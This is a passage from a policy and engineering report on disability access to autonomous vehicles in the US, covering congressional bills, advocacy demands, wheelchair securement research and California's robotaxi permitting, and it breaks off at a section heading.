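A bigger weakness is that both estimates put a value on removing transport barriers and then assume AVs would remove them. A cheap robotaxi with a usable app might well do that for a blind worker, but an ordinary car would not help a worker in a power wheelchair. Cost could also prevent people from using AVs, because about half of disabled adults under 65 in one federal survey lived in households with incomes below $25,000. The authors did not treat the gains as automatic, and urged developers and policymakers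 to pay more attention to disabled people's needs.

Disability organisations use such numbers too. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (CCD, 2023) gave Congress a later and larger estimate, from the National Disability Institute, of 4.4 million jobs and $867 billion in added GDP. CCD attributed these gains to "accessible, affordable, and sustainable AVs", a condition that is easily lost when somebody quotes only the total.

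### The SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act

A House subcommittee took up its first driverless-car bill in July 2017. By then the NFB was running radio advertisements with a new coalition of carmakers, SAFE, and groups for older people and people with hearing loss. It had also joined the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, which represented Ford, Volvo, Waymo, Uber and Lyft. Florida, Michigan and New York already required the operator of an automated vehicle to hold a driving licence, which meant passing a vision test. "That obviously freezes us out," said the NFB's spokesman, Chris Danielsen. David Strickland, the Safer Streets coalition's lawyer and a former head of NHTSA, spoke at the NFB's convention that month. He too argued that states had to change their licensing laws.

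Another alliance, the Coalition for Future Mobility, ran advertisements that autumn. Automotive Fleet reported that they invited people to "imagine how much safer our roads would be" and to tell Congress to "green-light autonomous vehicle testing and deployment". Riccobono's statement for the campaign added the condition that the technology be accessible "through nonvisual user interface options and nondiscriminatory public policy". Those were the NFB's two demands, and neither would provide cars with ramps for wheelchair users.

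The same coalition had 21 members, including ANCOR, an association of organisations that serve people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. ANCOR sent senators its own letter of support as part of its work with the coalition. Transportation Today reported that the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD), the NFB, the National Association of the Deaf and the NCD also issued statements in favour of the Senate bill. AAPD's president, Helena Berger, asked the committee to move the bill "promptly".

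The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act unanimously on 6 September 2017. An earlier draft contained a provision to promote disabled people's access to AVs, but the sponsors had dropped it by July. Advocates did get an advisory committee inside NHTSA. A separate bill from Representatives Gregg Harper and Debbie Dingell (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017) proposed a Disability Mobility Advisory Council to make recommendations on access. In *Harper Releases Statement on Passage Self-Driving Car Bill* (Vote Smart, 2017), Harper said that the SELF DRIVE Act included the "general intent" of that bill. The council could only advise. The draft before the subcommittee had left licensing to the states.

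The Senate's AV START Act had more for disabled people. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), a national non-profit, told supporters that it and its partners had drafted "many specific provisions" of the bill, and called the Senate's approach "dramatically superior" to the House's. One provision set up a working group to develop best practices for accessible controls and for physical access for people with motor impairments, and another dealt with licences. AFB had an obvious reason to advertise its influence, but its account is plausible because the licensing clause closely follows what the NCD had recommended two years earlier. If AFB is right, disability organisations had begun to draft parts of driverless-car law rather than just comment on it.

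The *American Vision for Safer Transportation through Advancement of Revolutionary Technologies Act* (2017) would have barred states from discriminating by disability when issuing licences for the use of highly automated vehicles, according to the official summary on GovInfo. This clause was narrower than the original demand. It would have stopped a state from turning down a blind applicant for being blind, but it is less clear that it would have stopped a state from requiring every passenger to hold a licence.

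AFB acknowledged that the bill created no new federal regulations on access, only "a process for tackling issues". Disability groups had endorsed a bill that still allowed companies to build cars that no power wheelchair could enter. They may have judged that a working group was the most they could get. Their support also gave companies a sympathetic argument for passing the rest of the bill.

### Why Congress passed neither bill

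The rest of the bill mattered far more to the industry. The House bill would have raised the yearly limit on exempt vehicles in stages from 2,500 per manufacturer to 100,000, according to the Congressional Record's *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017). The Senate committee's version would have raised it to 80,000, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act* (2023). Both bills would also have restricted states' power to regulate the design, construction and performance of AVs.

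Opposition was mostly about these powers, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Cities and safety advocates worried about losing state and local rules. Trial lawyers feared that companies would force injured people into private arbitration. Cyclists' and pedestrians' groups wanted more protection for people outside the car, and Democrats worried about truck drivers' jobs. Five senators, led by Dianne Feinstein of California, published a letter against the bill in March 2018. The sponsors offered a revised draft that December, with deadlines for new safety standards and clearer wording on preemption and liability. Feinstein and two of the others still refused to support it, and an attempt to attach the bill to a year-end spending package failed.

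The Eno Center's history mentions no opposition to the disability provisions. They failed because they were in the same bill as preemption and the larger exemptions. Representative Bob Latta introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in 2021, but it did not get out of committee.

### What CCD asked for in 2019

In December 2018, the month AV START failed, CCD's transport task force published a set of AV principles backed by 22 national organisations. In 2019, staff from House and Senate committees began drafting a joint bill and invited disability organisations, including the American Council of the Blind (ACB), to comment. In *Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, ACB told its members that a vision test "should be superfluous" for a self-driving car and that development must not slow down. It also wanted blind passengers to be able to find the car and, after the ride, their destination.

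Three co-chairs, from ACB, DREDF and Paralyzed Veterans of America, signed the August 2019 letter from the Consortium for Citizens with Disabilities (2019), as CCD was then called. CCD supported AV START's licensing clause but also demanded that legislation "should require full accessibility for all types of common and public use AVs". This demand clearly drew on the NCD's 2015 report, which used nearly the same words and which CCD cited.

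For CCD, full accessibility included ramps or lifts and wheelchair securement in public-use AVs, as well as an accessible human-machine interface (HMI), meaning the app, screens, sounds, buttons and signals that a rider and vehicle use to communicate. CCD asked for the interface to use speech, large print, pictures and touch, because one channel would not be enough. Riccobono had made the same point to engineers who thought people could simply talk to the car, which "won't work for people who are deaf or hard of hearing". CCD also wanted companies' safety reports to state whether disabled people had taken part in design and testing.

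CCD wanted any additional exemptions from NHTSA to go to fully accessible AVs. It opposed exemptions for shuttles and other vehicles meant for public transport, even for development and testing, unless the vehicles were fully accessible. The CCD Transportation Task Force kept the demand about public transport vehicles in the 2022 version of its principles.

### An exemption for helping disabled people

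By November 2019 CCD was commenting on draft language about disability exemptions. The idea came up again in July 2023, when a House subcommittee discussed a Republican draft from Latta and a Democratic one from Dingell. Latta's draft let a manufacturer seek an exemption from the safety standards on the ground that its vehicle would promote "transportation access for individuals with disabilities". CCD pointed out in a footnote to its 2023 letter that the draft set no limit on how many vehicles could qualify this way.

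Suppose a company builds a small electric robotaxi with no steering wheel. Its app works with a screen reader, the car gives spoken directions, and the buttons have raised symbols, but it has an ordinary floor and no ramp. Blind people could use it alone, and they are individuals with disabilities, so the company could argue that the car promotes their access to transport. The ground for exemption, as CCD described it, did not require the car to help people with any other disability. NHTSA could therefore grant the exemption even though a person in a power wheelchair could not board the car. The agency could have required a ramp as a condition, but the draft did not oblige it to.

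Such an exemption would have helped blind riders, and it is hard to tell them to wait until engineers have solved wheelchair access. A company building an accessible driverless vehicle might also need relief from standards written for ordinary cars.

CCD asked Congress to change the clause rather than delete it. It wanted wording that would push manufacturers to work on harder problems, such as designing a car that wheelchair users could ride in without leaving their chairs, and developing equipment that secures a wheelchair and its occupant without another person's help (automated securement). It asked Congress to "consider" limiting the exemption to vehicles accessible to all disabled people, with a minimum level of access. This was milder than its language in 2019, probably because the clause was already in the draft and an amendment looked more achievable. CCD also wanted a public database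 to record when a vehicle had received an exemption for disability access, and how it provided that access.

A strict version might have produced no vehicles at first, since CCD itself said that nobody sold a purpose-built wheelchair-accessible passenger car. But blind riders would have lost little, because a company could still have sought an exemption for the same robotaxi on the existing safety ground, within the existing limit, without claiming to serve disabled people in general.

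Fifteen organisations signed the 2023 letter, including the blindness organisations ACB and AFB but not the NFB. The disagreement over these demands was therefore not simply between wheelchair users and blind people.

Wheelchair users had a separate interest in exemptions. Many ride in vehicles that a specialist firm has fitted with a ramp. This work can nearly double the price, may require an exemption from safety standards and can leave the vehicle less safe in a crash. CCD acknowledged that disabled people "regularly choose access over safety" because they cannot buy a vehicle that offers both. It urged Congress to protect these exemptions until ordinary vehicles were accessible.

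Federal preemption also threatened state and local access rules. The 2021 bill, in the text on GovInfo, would have barred any state or local rule on AV design, construction or performance that was not identical to a federal standard. There was no federal accessibility standard for AV passenger cars, so a state rule requiring ramps would have had no identical federal standard. CCD warned that similar wording in 2023 might unintentionally override local access rules. It asked for an exception, a ban on forced arbitration, and an order to the Access Board to write the missing standards.

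### Who stood to gain from each clause

By the end of 2023 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. The licensing clause had advanced furthest in the drafts, and CCD "strongly" supported both the Republican and the Democratic versions. The clause would have helped anyone whose disability prevents them from driving, including people with epilepsy and many wheelchair users, though wheelchair users would still have needed a car they could get into. Companies would have gained passengers and a uniform national rule at almost no cost.

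Robotaxi passengers now have less need for a federal clause. California's rule treats the occupant of a driverless car as a passenger, and blind people there ride alone without the federal clause. It would matter more to a blind person who wanted to own a self-driving car or who lived in a state that still required a licensed operator.

An advisory council would mainly have helped the organisations with seats on it. They would have heard about designs earlier and could have put objections on record, but NHTSA could have ignored those objections. The disability exemption offered manufacturers an immediate legal benefit, but the benefit to disabled people depended on which vehicles manufacturers chose to build. CCD's demands for accessible vehicles and binding standards would have helped wheelchair users most and cost companies most. Neither 2023 draft ordered the Access Board to write standards,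 so CCD asked for this to be added.

In January 2024 a new House bill addressed only the licensing demand. It would bar states from issuing licences in a way that prevented a disabled person from riding as a passenger in a fully autonomous vehicle. This was closer to the original demand than the 2017 wording. The Office of Rep. Stanton (2024) named the NFB, the Blinded Veterans Association and Waymo as supporters.

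## What a wheelchair user needs from a driverless car, and the guides written from 2018

CCD had asked Congress for "full accessibility" in AVs used by the public, but vehicle makers needed more specific guidance. Without a driver, the rider or the vehicle has to do everything a driver or attendant does now, from finding the right car to getting out in an emergency. Blind and deaf riders mostly need changes to the app, sounds and screens. People who stay in their wheelchairs also need a different floor, door and seat belt, and a way to fasten the chair without a helper. Carmakers, engineers and federal officials published several voluntary guides to these needs.

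### Booking and finding the car

The most detailed list of needs came from three workshops that the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, the carmakers' trade body, held in 2019, each with about 70 participants. Its *AVs Accessibility Workshop Series Report* (2019) sorts the participants' suggestions into 24 needs and 76 technical points. To book a ride, blind people need an app that works by speech or touch, and deaf people need one that works without sound. People with cognitive disabilities may need fewer words on the screen. Some disabled people have no smartphone or bank account, so participants suggested kiosks, booking through a person, and other ways to pay. Wheelchair users would want a car whose equipment fits their own chair. Participants also wanted companies to store riders' preferences instead of medical details, and did not want riders to have to declare a guide dog if that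 might lead to discrimination.

A blind rider then has to find the right car among several at the kerb. Waymo's app plays the melody, gives walking directions and can sound the car's horn. Blind people's organisations worked with Waymo on these sounds, according to the National Council on Disability's *Ground Transportation for People with Mobility Disabilities 2025* (2025). The rider can also set the car to circle the block so that they need not cross the street. Deaf riders can reach Waymo's support staff by text chat, and the National Association of the Deaf advised on that feature.

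Wheelchair users need the car to stop where there is room for a ramp. Brad Duerstock, a Purdue University engineer, told the council that the app should show live video of the ground outside so riders can check the space before they lower the ramp. Doors should also open automatically, because many people cannot pull a handle.

### Ramps, floors and doors

*Tools for Improving Wheelchair Transportation Safety*, a presentation by Hu, Manary and other University of Michigan engineers, reports that wheelchair users strongly prefer ramps to lifts. The ramp's required length depends on the height of the vehicle's floor and the slope. At a slope of 1:6, the ramp rises one inch for every six inches it extends.

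For example, a car whose floor is 15 inches above the kerb needs 15 × 6 = 90 inches of ramp at a slope of 1:6, or seven and a half feet. If a battery under the floor raises it by 4 inches, the ramp grows by 24 inches, to 114. The rider also needs about four feet beyond the end of the ramp to line up the chair, and many pavements are not that wide.

Even this ramp would be too steep under the 1:12 ADA slope that workshop participants cited. At that slope, the two ramps in the example would have to be 180 and 228 inches long, longer than many cars. The Access Board had issued newer guidelines for buses and vans, but the Department of Transportation had not adopted them when the workshops took place. Neither version applies to a robotaxi that is legally an ordinary car.

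The practical answer is to lower the floor. Hu and colleagues advise a door sill less than 10 inches high, so that a ramp can be workable and legal. Firms that convert minivans for wheelchair users remove the whole floor and fit a lower one. That is much harder in an electric car with its battery under the floor, though suspension that lowers the car at the kerb can help.

The ADA guidelines for vehicles call for a doorway at least 56 inches high, which is enough for about 95 per cent of people in manual and power wheelchairs but not for the tallest scooter users. Workshop participants asked for at least 60 inches. The guidelines also reserve a floor space of 30 by 48 inches for each wheelchair. That figure is based on wheelchairs from the 1970s, and many of today's are bigger.

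### Fastening the wheelchair

Most passengers who travel in their wheelchairs rely on a four-point tie-down. A helper hooks four straps from the vehicle floor to strong points on the frame, tightens them, then routes a lap and shoulder belt around the armrests and across the rider. Few wheelchair users can reach all four points themselves. *Development of an Automated Wheelchair Tiedown Restraint System* (Klinich, Manary and colleagues, 2022), a Michigan study for NHTSA, notes that fastening the belt often requires a stranger to touch the rider, which can be uncomfortable.

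They compared four systems on the three things that an AV would need:

| System | Can the rider use it alone? | Strong enough for a crash in a small vehicle? | Fits many wheelchairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four straps and a belt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary docking station and a belt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rear-facing bay on a bus | Yes | No | Yes |
| Universal docking and an automatic belt | Yes | Yes | Yes, with matching parts on chair and vehicle |

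An ordinary docking station locks onto a metal part under the wheelchair, and that part can catch on door thresholds and rough ground. Installers match each station to one owner and one van. In one study, half the users needed several attempts to dock. Rear-facing bays work on city buses because a heavy bus slows down less violently in a crash, but they are not strong enough for a vehicle the size of a minivan.

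The wheelchair also has to withstand a crash. WC19 is a voluntary American standard, in place since 1999, for wheelchairs that people use as vehicle seats. Testers strap the chair and a crash dummy to a sled and reproduce a 48 km/h (30 mph) frontal crash with a peak deceleration of about 20 times gravity. To pass, the chair must not break, the dummy must still be sitting in it, and neither may move too far. The standard has no side-impact test. WC19 chairs also have four marked points where the straps attach.

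Most wheelchairs sold do not meet WC19. The WC19 option usually adds $200 to $400 to the price of a chair, which is $2,000 to $15,000 or more. But Medicare pays only for what a person needs at home, and private insurers usually do the same. Klinich and colleagues were disappointed to find that many campaigners for safe wheelchair travel had never heard of the option. Manufacturers do not add it after purchase, and people typically wait five years for a new chair.

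### A universal coupling, and the Michigan tests

The Universal Docking Interface Geometry (UDIG) would let any wheelchair fitted with it dock in any vehicle with a matching dock, much as a standard coupling lets any lorry tow any trailer. It specifies two vertical tubes at the lower back of the wheelchair, each 22 mm thick and 75 mm long. They stand 222 to 333 mm apart, with their lower ends 203 mm above the floor. To stop a heavy power chair from tipping, a horizontal bar can join the tops of the tubes. The rider backs up until the tubes touch the dock and presses a button, and hooks in the vehicle move outwards to grip the tubes. Because the tubes are behind the chair, they do not reduce its ground clearance.

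WC19 has included the UDIG measurements in an annex for years, but in 2022 no product on sale used them. The design needs tubes on the wheelchair and a dock in the vehicle that grips them, so neither wheelchair makers nor carmakers gain much by adding their part first.

The Michigan engineers built docks for two minivan test rigs, tubes for one manual and one power wheelchair, and a powered arm that lowers a seat belt over the rider. Only one rig had the arm, and in the other a researcher moved the belt. Eight wheelchair users each tried up to eight arrangements, for a total of 59 trials. Riders took an average of just over two minutes to get into position, dock and put on the belt, and about one minute to leave. In 28 per cent of trials the hooks did not fully engage at the first attempt and the rider had to realign the chair. Two riders had too little hand movement to work the buttons.

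The belt was a bigger problem than the dock. In one arrangement, the lap belt fitted only three of seven people reasonably well. It sat too high on the others, in some cases across the abdomen. Some riders could not adjust it, and others did not want to. Volunteers had to be able to move from their own wheelchairs into the study's, which excluded the people who most need to travel in their own chairs. The researchers acknowledged that their volunteers had relatively mild impairments.

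The team then ran 18 crash tests on a sled. In the frontal tests, everything stayed within the WC19 limits except one power wheelchair, which moved 598 mm, against a limit of 200 mm, when two bolts sheared and its attachments failed. With stronger bolts and more steel it moved 107 mm and passed, although the estimated probability of injury was 20 per cent, compared with 11 or 12 per cent in the manual chair. Side impacts were harder to protect against. Computer models showed that belts alone would not keep the rider in the chair when the car was hit on the far side, so a supplier designed an airbag that hangs from the centre of the roof. With this airbag, the estimated injury risk was close to zero and the docks held, but part of a manual wheelchair's frame came apart.

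Members of a disability advocacy group said that the first attachments for the manual chair were too heavy, so the engineers made a lighter set, which also passed. By 2023 they had reduced the weight to two pounds (Orton, Manary and colleagues, 2023, *Volunteer Evaluation of Prototype Integrated Wheelchair Seating Stations with UDIG-Compatible Docking Systems*). Thirty-three wheelchair users had taken part by then, and all of them docked successfully in every trial after watching a short video. When riders put on the belt, it still caught on the wheelchair in 21 per cent of trials.

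These results show that automated securement can work for people who can steer accurately and press a button, but not yet that the belt is safe for most riders. Many people will also arrive in wheelchairs without UDIG tubes, and the ADA bars public transport operators from refusing them. Klinich and colleagues therefore expected AVs to need either straps and a human helper as well, or docking that needs no special parts.

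### The ride, the exit and an emergency

A human driver can see whether passengers are ready to leave, but a driverless car needs the rider to signal by voice or touch, because a fastened wheelchair does not mean its occupant is ready. During the ride, blind people need spoken information about the route and any delay, and deaf people need the same information on a screen. Wheelchair users often cannot see well out of the windows, so the screen must be within their view. People with cognitive disabilities may want reassurance that the car is going the right way, or a warning before it enters a noisy area.

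These needs can conflict. The constant speech that helps a blind passenger may overwhelm an autistic one, so riders need adjustable settings. In *Driving Towards Inclusion* (2025), Bastola, Wang and colleagues found that nearly all earlier reviews of in-car technology had ignored personalisation. They warn that ignoring it favours people with some disabilities and can make the technology useless for people with others.

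At the destination, blind riders and deaf riders need a warning if a car or bicycle is approaching the door. Wheelchair users need a drop-off point with a usable path to an accessible entrance. In the Michigan trials, most riders could drive their wheelchairs straight out from the second row, but those in the front row had to reverse.

Emergencies are the least developed part of the guidance. Workshop participants wanted several ways to call for help, preferably from a person, and training for emergency crews. They also wanted backup for the ramp, since a rider in a heavy chair could not leave without it. The dock needs a backup for the same reason. Researchers developing a UDIG system for buses in the 2000s improved its emergency release in response to a focus group of wheelchair users.

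### Who wrote the guides

Before the workshops, the NFB and the carmakers' alliance held a conference in Baltimore in October 2017. The Auto Alliance's *Conference on Autonomous Vehicles and the Disability Community* (2017) lists speakers from seven disability organisations, including PVA and the National Down Syndrome Society, and from General Motors, Audi, Daimler and Volvo. As co-host, the NFB had more control than disability organisations usually have at an industry event.

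The 2019 workshops were the carmakers' project, but many CCD members took part, and the needs in the report came largely from discussions with them. Participants did not rank those needs, and every page carries a notice that the report does not represent the views of the alliance or its members. The report recommends that companies consult disabled people during design, but no company promised to do so.

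SAE International, the engineers' body, issued J3171 in November 2019 and has since revised it as *Identifying Automated Driving Systems-Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs) Passenger Issues for Persons with Disabilities* (2025). It covers shared driverless vehicles that people book on request, and concentrates on visual, cognitive and physical impairments. It leaves out lifts, ramps and wheelchair securement because other SAE committees deal with them, so an engineer could follow all of J3171 and still design a car that no power-wheelchair user could board. SAE's public description of J3171 names no disability organisation among its contributors, so it is hard to judge how much say disabled people had.

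SAE International's *Recommendations for ADS-DVs to Accommodate the Needs of People with Disabilities* (2026), or J3261, goes further. It is a "recommended practice" that covers the whole trip and includes wheelchair users. It is meant for people who are "willing and able to travel independently". SAE acknowledges that a feature that helps one group may make things worse for another, and leaves designers to resolve such conflicts.

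The US Department of Transportation offered prizes through its Inclusive Design Challenge, which opened in April 2020. It chose ten finalists and in 2022 named Duerstock's Purdue team the winner. The department encouraged teams to seek disabled people's views but left each team to decide how.

Purdue's prototype, EASI RIDER, had a ramp stored in the floor, an automatic dock and an accessible interface. Purdue's partner BraunAbility, which makes wheelchair vans, designed the dock to adjust to the height of a pin on the wheelchair. Nobody was making wheelchairs with a suitable pin, so the prototype met the same obstacle as UDIG. Some of the team have since worked on a tool for judging whether an AV design is accessible or easy to adapt. A coalition called SecureRide is trying to write common securement standards for cars, buses, trains and planes.

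The Michigan engineers, who partnered with May Mobility, were also among the ten finalists. They improved their docks and tested them with more volunteers in electric vehicles, but May Mobility's accessible vans still carry attendants. In July 2025 the National Council on Disability found that no robotaxi anywhere could pick up a wheelchair user, secure the chair and complete the trip without human help.

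### Why the guides bind nobody

The SAE documents and WC19 are voluntary, the workshop report records discussions, and the Challenge was a competition. The binding rules cover little of this subject. The federal safety standards cover wheelchair lifts but not wheelchairs used as seats, and the ADA's transport rules rely on a driver or other employee to help with ramps and straps.

The Access Board has held a public dialogue on inclusive AV design, according to NMEDA's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a page by the trade association for firms that adapt vehicles. CCD asks Congress to order the Board to write a standard. It also asks for money for the work and a deadline for the Departments of Justice and Transportation to adopt the standard. The delay over the Board's newer bus and van guidelines shows why the deadline matters.

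In December 2025 the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (CCD) sent Congress a draft bill that would also require safety standards for ramps and automated restraints. A provision before Congress in 2026 dealt with securement separately. CCD wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to write the industry's existing standards for independent securement into the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. This could end the deadlock over docking, since wheelchair makers would know which coupling to build for. But a vehicle standard would not make insurers pay for the parts on the chair or require robotaxi companies to buy accessible vehicles.

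### The manufacturers' case

Carmakers told the 2019 workshops that a new vehicle technology usually takes five years to reach the market and another three to ten to be fitted across all their models. They also said they freeze a design about 18 months before production. Adding a ramp and a lower floor late is therefore expensive. This supports disability organisations' argument for including access from the start, but a law passed now would have little effect on vehicles already close to production.

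The manufacturers' strongest argument concerns crash safety. A carmaker designs and tests its own seats but cannot control which wheelchair a passenger brings. UMTRI's *Evaluation of Wheelchair Tiedown Loads*, a project of the same Michigan institute, notes that wheelchairs can weigh much more than vehicle seats, and floors and anchors have to withstand the extra load. The 48-inch wheelchair space does not fit between the front and middle door pillars of a current minivan. The Michigan engineers found that it has to extend backwards, where it partly blocks the side door and puts the usual shoulder-belt mounting too far forward. Companies also have no agreed side-impact test for showing that their designs are safe.

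The market is also small. Federal survey figures in the Michigan study imply that about a million Americans with travel-limiting disabilities use power wheelchairs. Development costs about the same for a few thousand vehicles as for a few hundred thousand, so it adds more to the cost of each accessible vehicle. But manual-wheelchair and scooter users can also use a ramp, and a robotaxi company needs enough accessible vehicles to cover a city rather than one for each customer.

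General Motors got closest to selling a wheelchair-accessible driverless vehicle. In 2023 its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, showed a working prototype of a wheelchair-accessible Origin, with a ramp, extra floor space and clamps for the chair. BraunAbility and the securement company Q'Straint helped to design it over three years. Dozens of disability advocates advised on the design, and wheelchair users tried early versions. GM had applied in 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, which had no steering wheel. In June 2024 it stopped the project, citing the two-year wait for a decision and the limit on how many exempt vehicles it could sell. By then California had also suspended Cruise's permit, after one of its ordinary cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

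## California's robotaxi permits and company funding of disability groups, from 2018

General Motors could cancel the accessible Origin because no regulator had required its subsidiary Cruise to carry wheelchair users. California had an early chance to impose such a requirement. Its Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it. The CPUC adopted an accessibility goal in 2020, but in August 2026 it was still approving Waymo's expansion without any conditions about wheelchairs. Over the same years, driverless vehicle companies sponsored disability organisations' events and programmes and invited their staff onto advisory committees. Disabled people disagree about whether the state should have required accessible cars and whether working with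 the companies is a good way to get them.

### A goal without a requirement

In May 2018 the CPUC set up two pilot programmes, one for AVs with a safety driver and one for AVs without. Companies in the pilots could carry passengers but not charge them. In December 2019, before it allowed fares, the CPUC asked how it should define accessibility and measure progress.

City agencies made the strongest demands, according to the CPUC's summary of the comments. Los Angeles's transport department wanted "universal design", meaning anyone could use the whole service without modifications. It also wanted companies to submit accessibility plans before joining even a pilot. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and the county transport authority proposed a goal of equivalent service for disabled people, including wheelchair users. The California Council of the Blind suggested that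 the CPUC and the companies ask disabled people to help define accessibility.

Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and the autonomous-vehicle developer Aurora accepted a broad definition but opposed detailed goals, which they thought could discourage innovation and delay the industry. Cruise preferred an incentive and pointed to California's ride-hailing law, under which Uber and Lyft collect 10 cents a ride to help pay for wheelchair-accessible service.

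The CPUC's draft decision, by Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, sided with the companies. She wrote that access requirements "could delay the development of the AV technology" and might not expand access. Most AV companies adapted cars built by other firms, so they might not be able to get accessible ones. Waymo gave much the same explanation in Washington, D.C., years later.

DREDF and Disability Rights California, another legal advocacy organisation, opposed the draft on 2 November 2020. In DREDF's *Comments on Proposed Decision of California PUC Commissioner Shiroma* (2020), they argued that the ADA binds the CPUC itself as a public body, so it may not run a permit scheme that excludes disabled people. They wanted every applicant to submit a Disability Access Plan for public comment, and a deadline for each fleet to have enough wheelchair-accessible AVs to provide equivalent service, with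 the same area, waiting times, fares and hours as for other passengers.

This was an ambitious reading of the ADA, because federal regulations don't require a taxi company that buys only ordinary cars to have an accessible one. DREDF relied on a federal court's ruling earlier that year in a case against Uber. The court held that a transport company must obey the Act's general ban on discrimination as well as its rules about buying vehicles. The CPUC may not have needed the ADA, because state law gives it broad power to regulate companies that carry passengers.

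The CPUC adopted the final decision on 19 November 2020. Its goal was to extend the benefits of AVs to all of California's communities, "including people with disabilities". The CPUC had added those four words to the draft and removed the passage about delay. Letters from DREDF and from SFMTA, which again asked for a goal of equivalent service, may explain the changes. The CPUC still declined to define accessibility and did not require accessible vehicles.

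Companies did have to submit a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan must explain how passengers will identify, enter and leave the car and how they can reach the company during a ride. It must also make these safety measures accessible to all passengers, including those with limited mobility or impaired vision. A company can meet these requirements with a car that no power wheelchair can enter, as Waymo's repeated approvals have shown.

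### Counting wheelchair trips

The CPUC instead relied on information from companies, announcing that they would report on wheelchair-accessible rides and on their engagement with accessibility advocates (CPUC, 2020). Its draft list of data to report included the number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles in service and the number of accessible rides requested, completed, and not provided because no vehicle was available (CPUC, 2020). The last figure is important because a count of completed rides alone would leave out people who asked for a ride and did not get one.

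*Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020), an opinion piece in Streetsblog SF, objected that companies could interpret accessible service as they liked and then simply report on it. It warned that a lack of standards "could lock in" inadequate vehicle designs.

Reports can put pressure on a company only if outsiders can read them. AV operators have claimed confidentiality for much of their data, and the public versions are heavily redacted. Monthly totals of paid-service trips, passengers and miles are public, but they do not show how many wheelchair users asked Waymo for a ride, how long they waited or how many did not get one. Companies in the pilot programme also report totals for wheelchair-accessible rides, according to the CPUC, but Waymo's main business has long operated outside the pilots.

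Ride-hailing companies have to report more about accessible service than robotaxi companies do. In the third quarter of 2022, the average response time for a wheelchair-accessible ride in San Francisco was about 18 minutes with Uber and 15 with Lyft, according to SFMTA's *Accessible Emerging Private Passenger Services*. Ridership was still below its pre-pandemic level.

The 10-cent fee has also paid for wheelchair-accessible rides. *Don't Keep Us Out of the Revolution!* (Heuser, 2024) reported that ride-hailing companies had spent $54.9 million on such rides and outreach by 2024. About 90 per cent of that went on partnerships with outside firms that had accessible vehicles. The CPUC reimbursed the companies $28.1 million and gave more than $23 million to local and regional carriers.

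The ride-hailing programme does not cover robotaxis, although Cruise recommended it as a model in 2020. CPUC's *Decision Closing Proceeding* ended the rulemaking on the programme in January 2026, so the agency would probably need a new proceeding, and perhaps a new law, to add robotaxis.

### The 2023 vote and the rules since

Cruise applied in November 2021 to charge for driverless rides, and the California Public Utilities Commission approved the application in June 2022, according to the commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. In its *Reply to Protest and Comments to Application for Driverless Deployment Permit* (2021), Cruise cited 19 letters of support, some from "the disability community", as evidence that the permit would make transport more accessible.

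The CPUC made its larger decision on 10 August 2023, allowing both Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Disabled people commented on both sides at the hearing, which lasted about five hours. Katie Heuser, the University of California, Berkeley, researcher whose figures appear above, had discussed the decision with disability organisations while interning at SFMTA that summer. Some people told her that robotaxis were the true answer to their transport problems. Others thought the cars were unsafe, or doubted that they would serve people with different disabilities.

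San Francisco's Mayor's Office on Disability, SFMTA and the county transport authority took a middle position. They were enthusiastic about the technology but wanted companies to expand in stages, publish more data and provide equivalent service to wheelchair users. The CPUC approved the expansion without requiring this and promised to keep developing its accessibility policy through later rulemaking.

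Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, welcomed the vote and listed accessibility among the benefits that more San Franciscans would now experience, according to KSL's *San Francisco 'robotaxi' service by autonomous vehicles gets greenlight for 24/7 operations*. Her claim about accessibility was fair for many blind people, but wheelchair users who could not leave their chairs got a van with a human driver, which Waymo provided voluntarily through another firm.

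Cruise stopped work on the wheelchair-accessible Origin after its October 2023 crash, about eight months before General Motors ended the whole Origin project. The crash had nothing to do with wheelchair access, but no other company was developing an accessible robotaxi for San Francisco, so there was nothing to replace the Origin.

The rulemaking that the CPUC had promised began in 2025. The CPUC's draft *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules* has pages of questions about children travelling alone, shared rides, airports and customer support. Accessibility comes up once in the questions, as an example of what a safety plan might cover for a vehicle built without a steering wheel. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed that September, covers exemptions, suspended permits, disclosure of where AVs can operate, airports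 and purpose-built vehicles. It would clarify that a company needs no exemption for a purpose-built car without windscreen wipers or a rear-view mirror if state and federal law do not require them. The CPUC's working group on AV accessibility was inactive by 2024.

Waymo's latest approval shows how hard it is to raise wheelchair access under the current rules. In January 2026 the company asked to expand in northern and southern California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. Twenty-nine organisations and individuals supported the request, including LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, the National Federation of the Blind of California and the Foundation Fighting Blindness. They generally cited safety, accessibility, and economic and environmental benefits. No disability organisation protested; the only protests came from San Diego's public transport agency and its taxi committee.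 The agency feared, among other things, that stalled cars would disrupt its buses, trolleys and paratransit, the door-to-door service for disabled passengers.

Staff rejected both protests for raising questions of policy, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). At this stage, staff may consider only whether the company's safety plan meets the existing rules. They would probably have rejected an organisation's protest about the lack of a ramp for the same reason, so the absence of such protests is weak evidence of what wheelchair users thought. The approval took effect on 14 August.

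### Eight interviews about robotaxis

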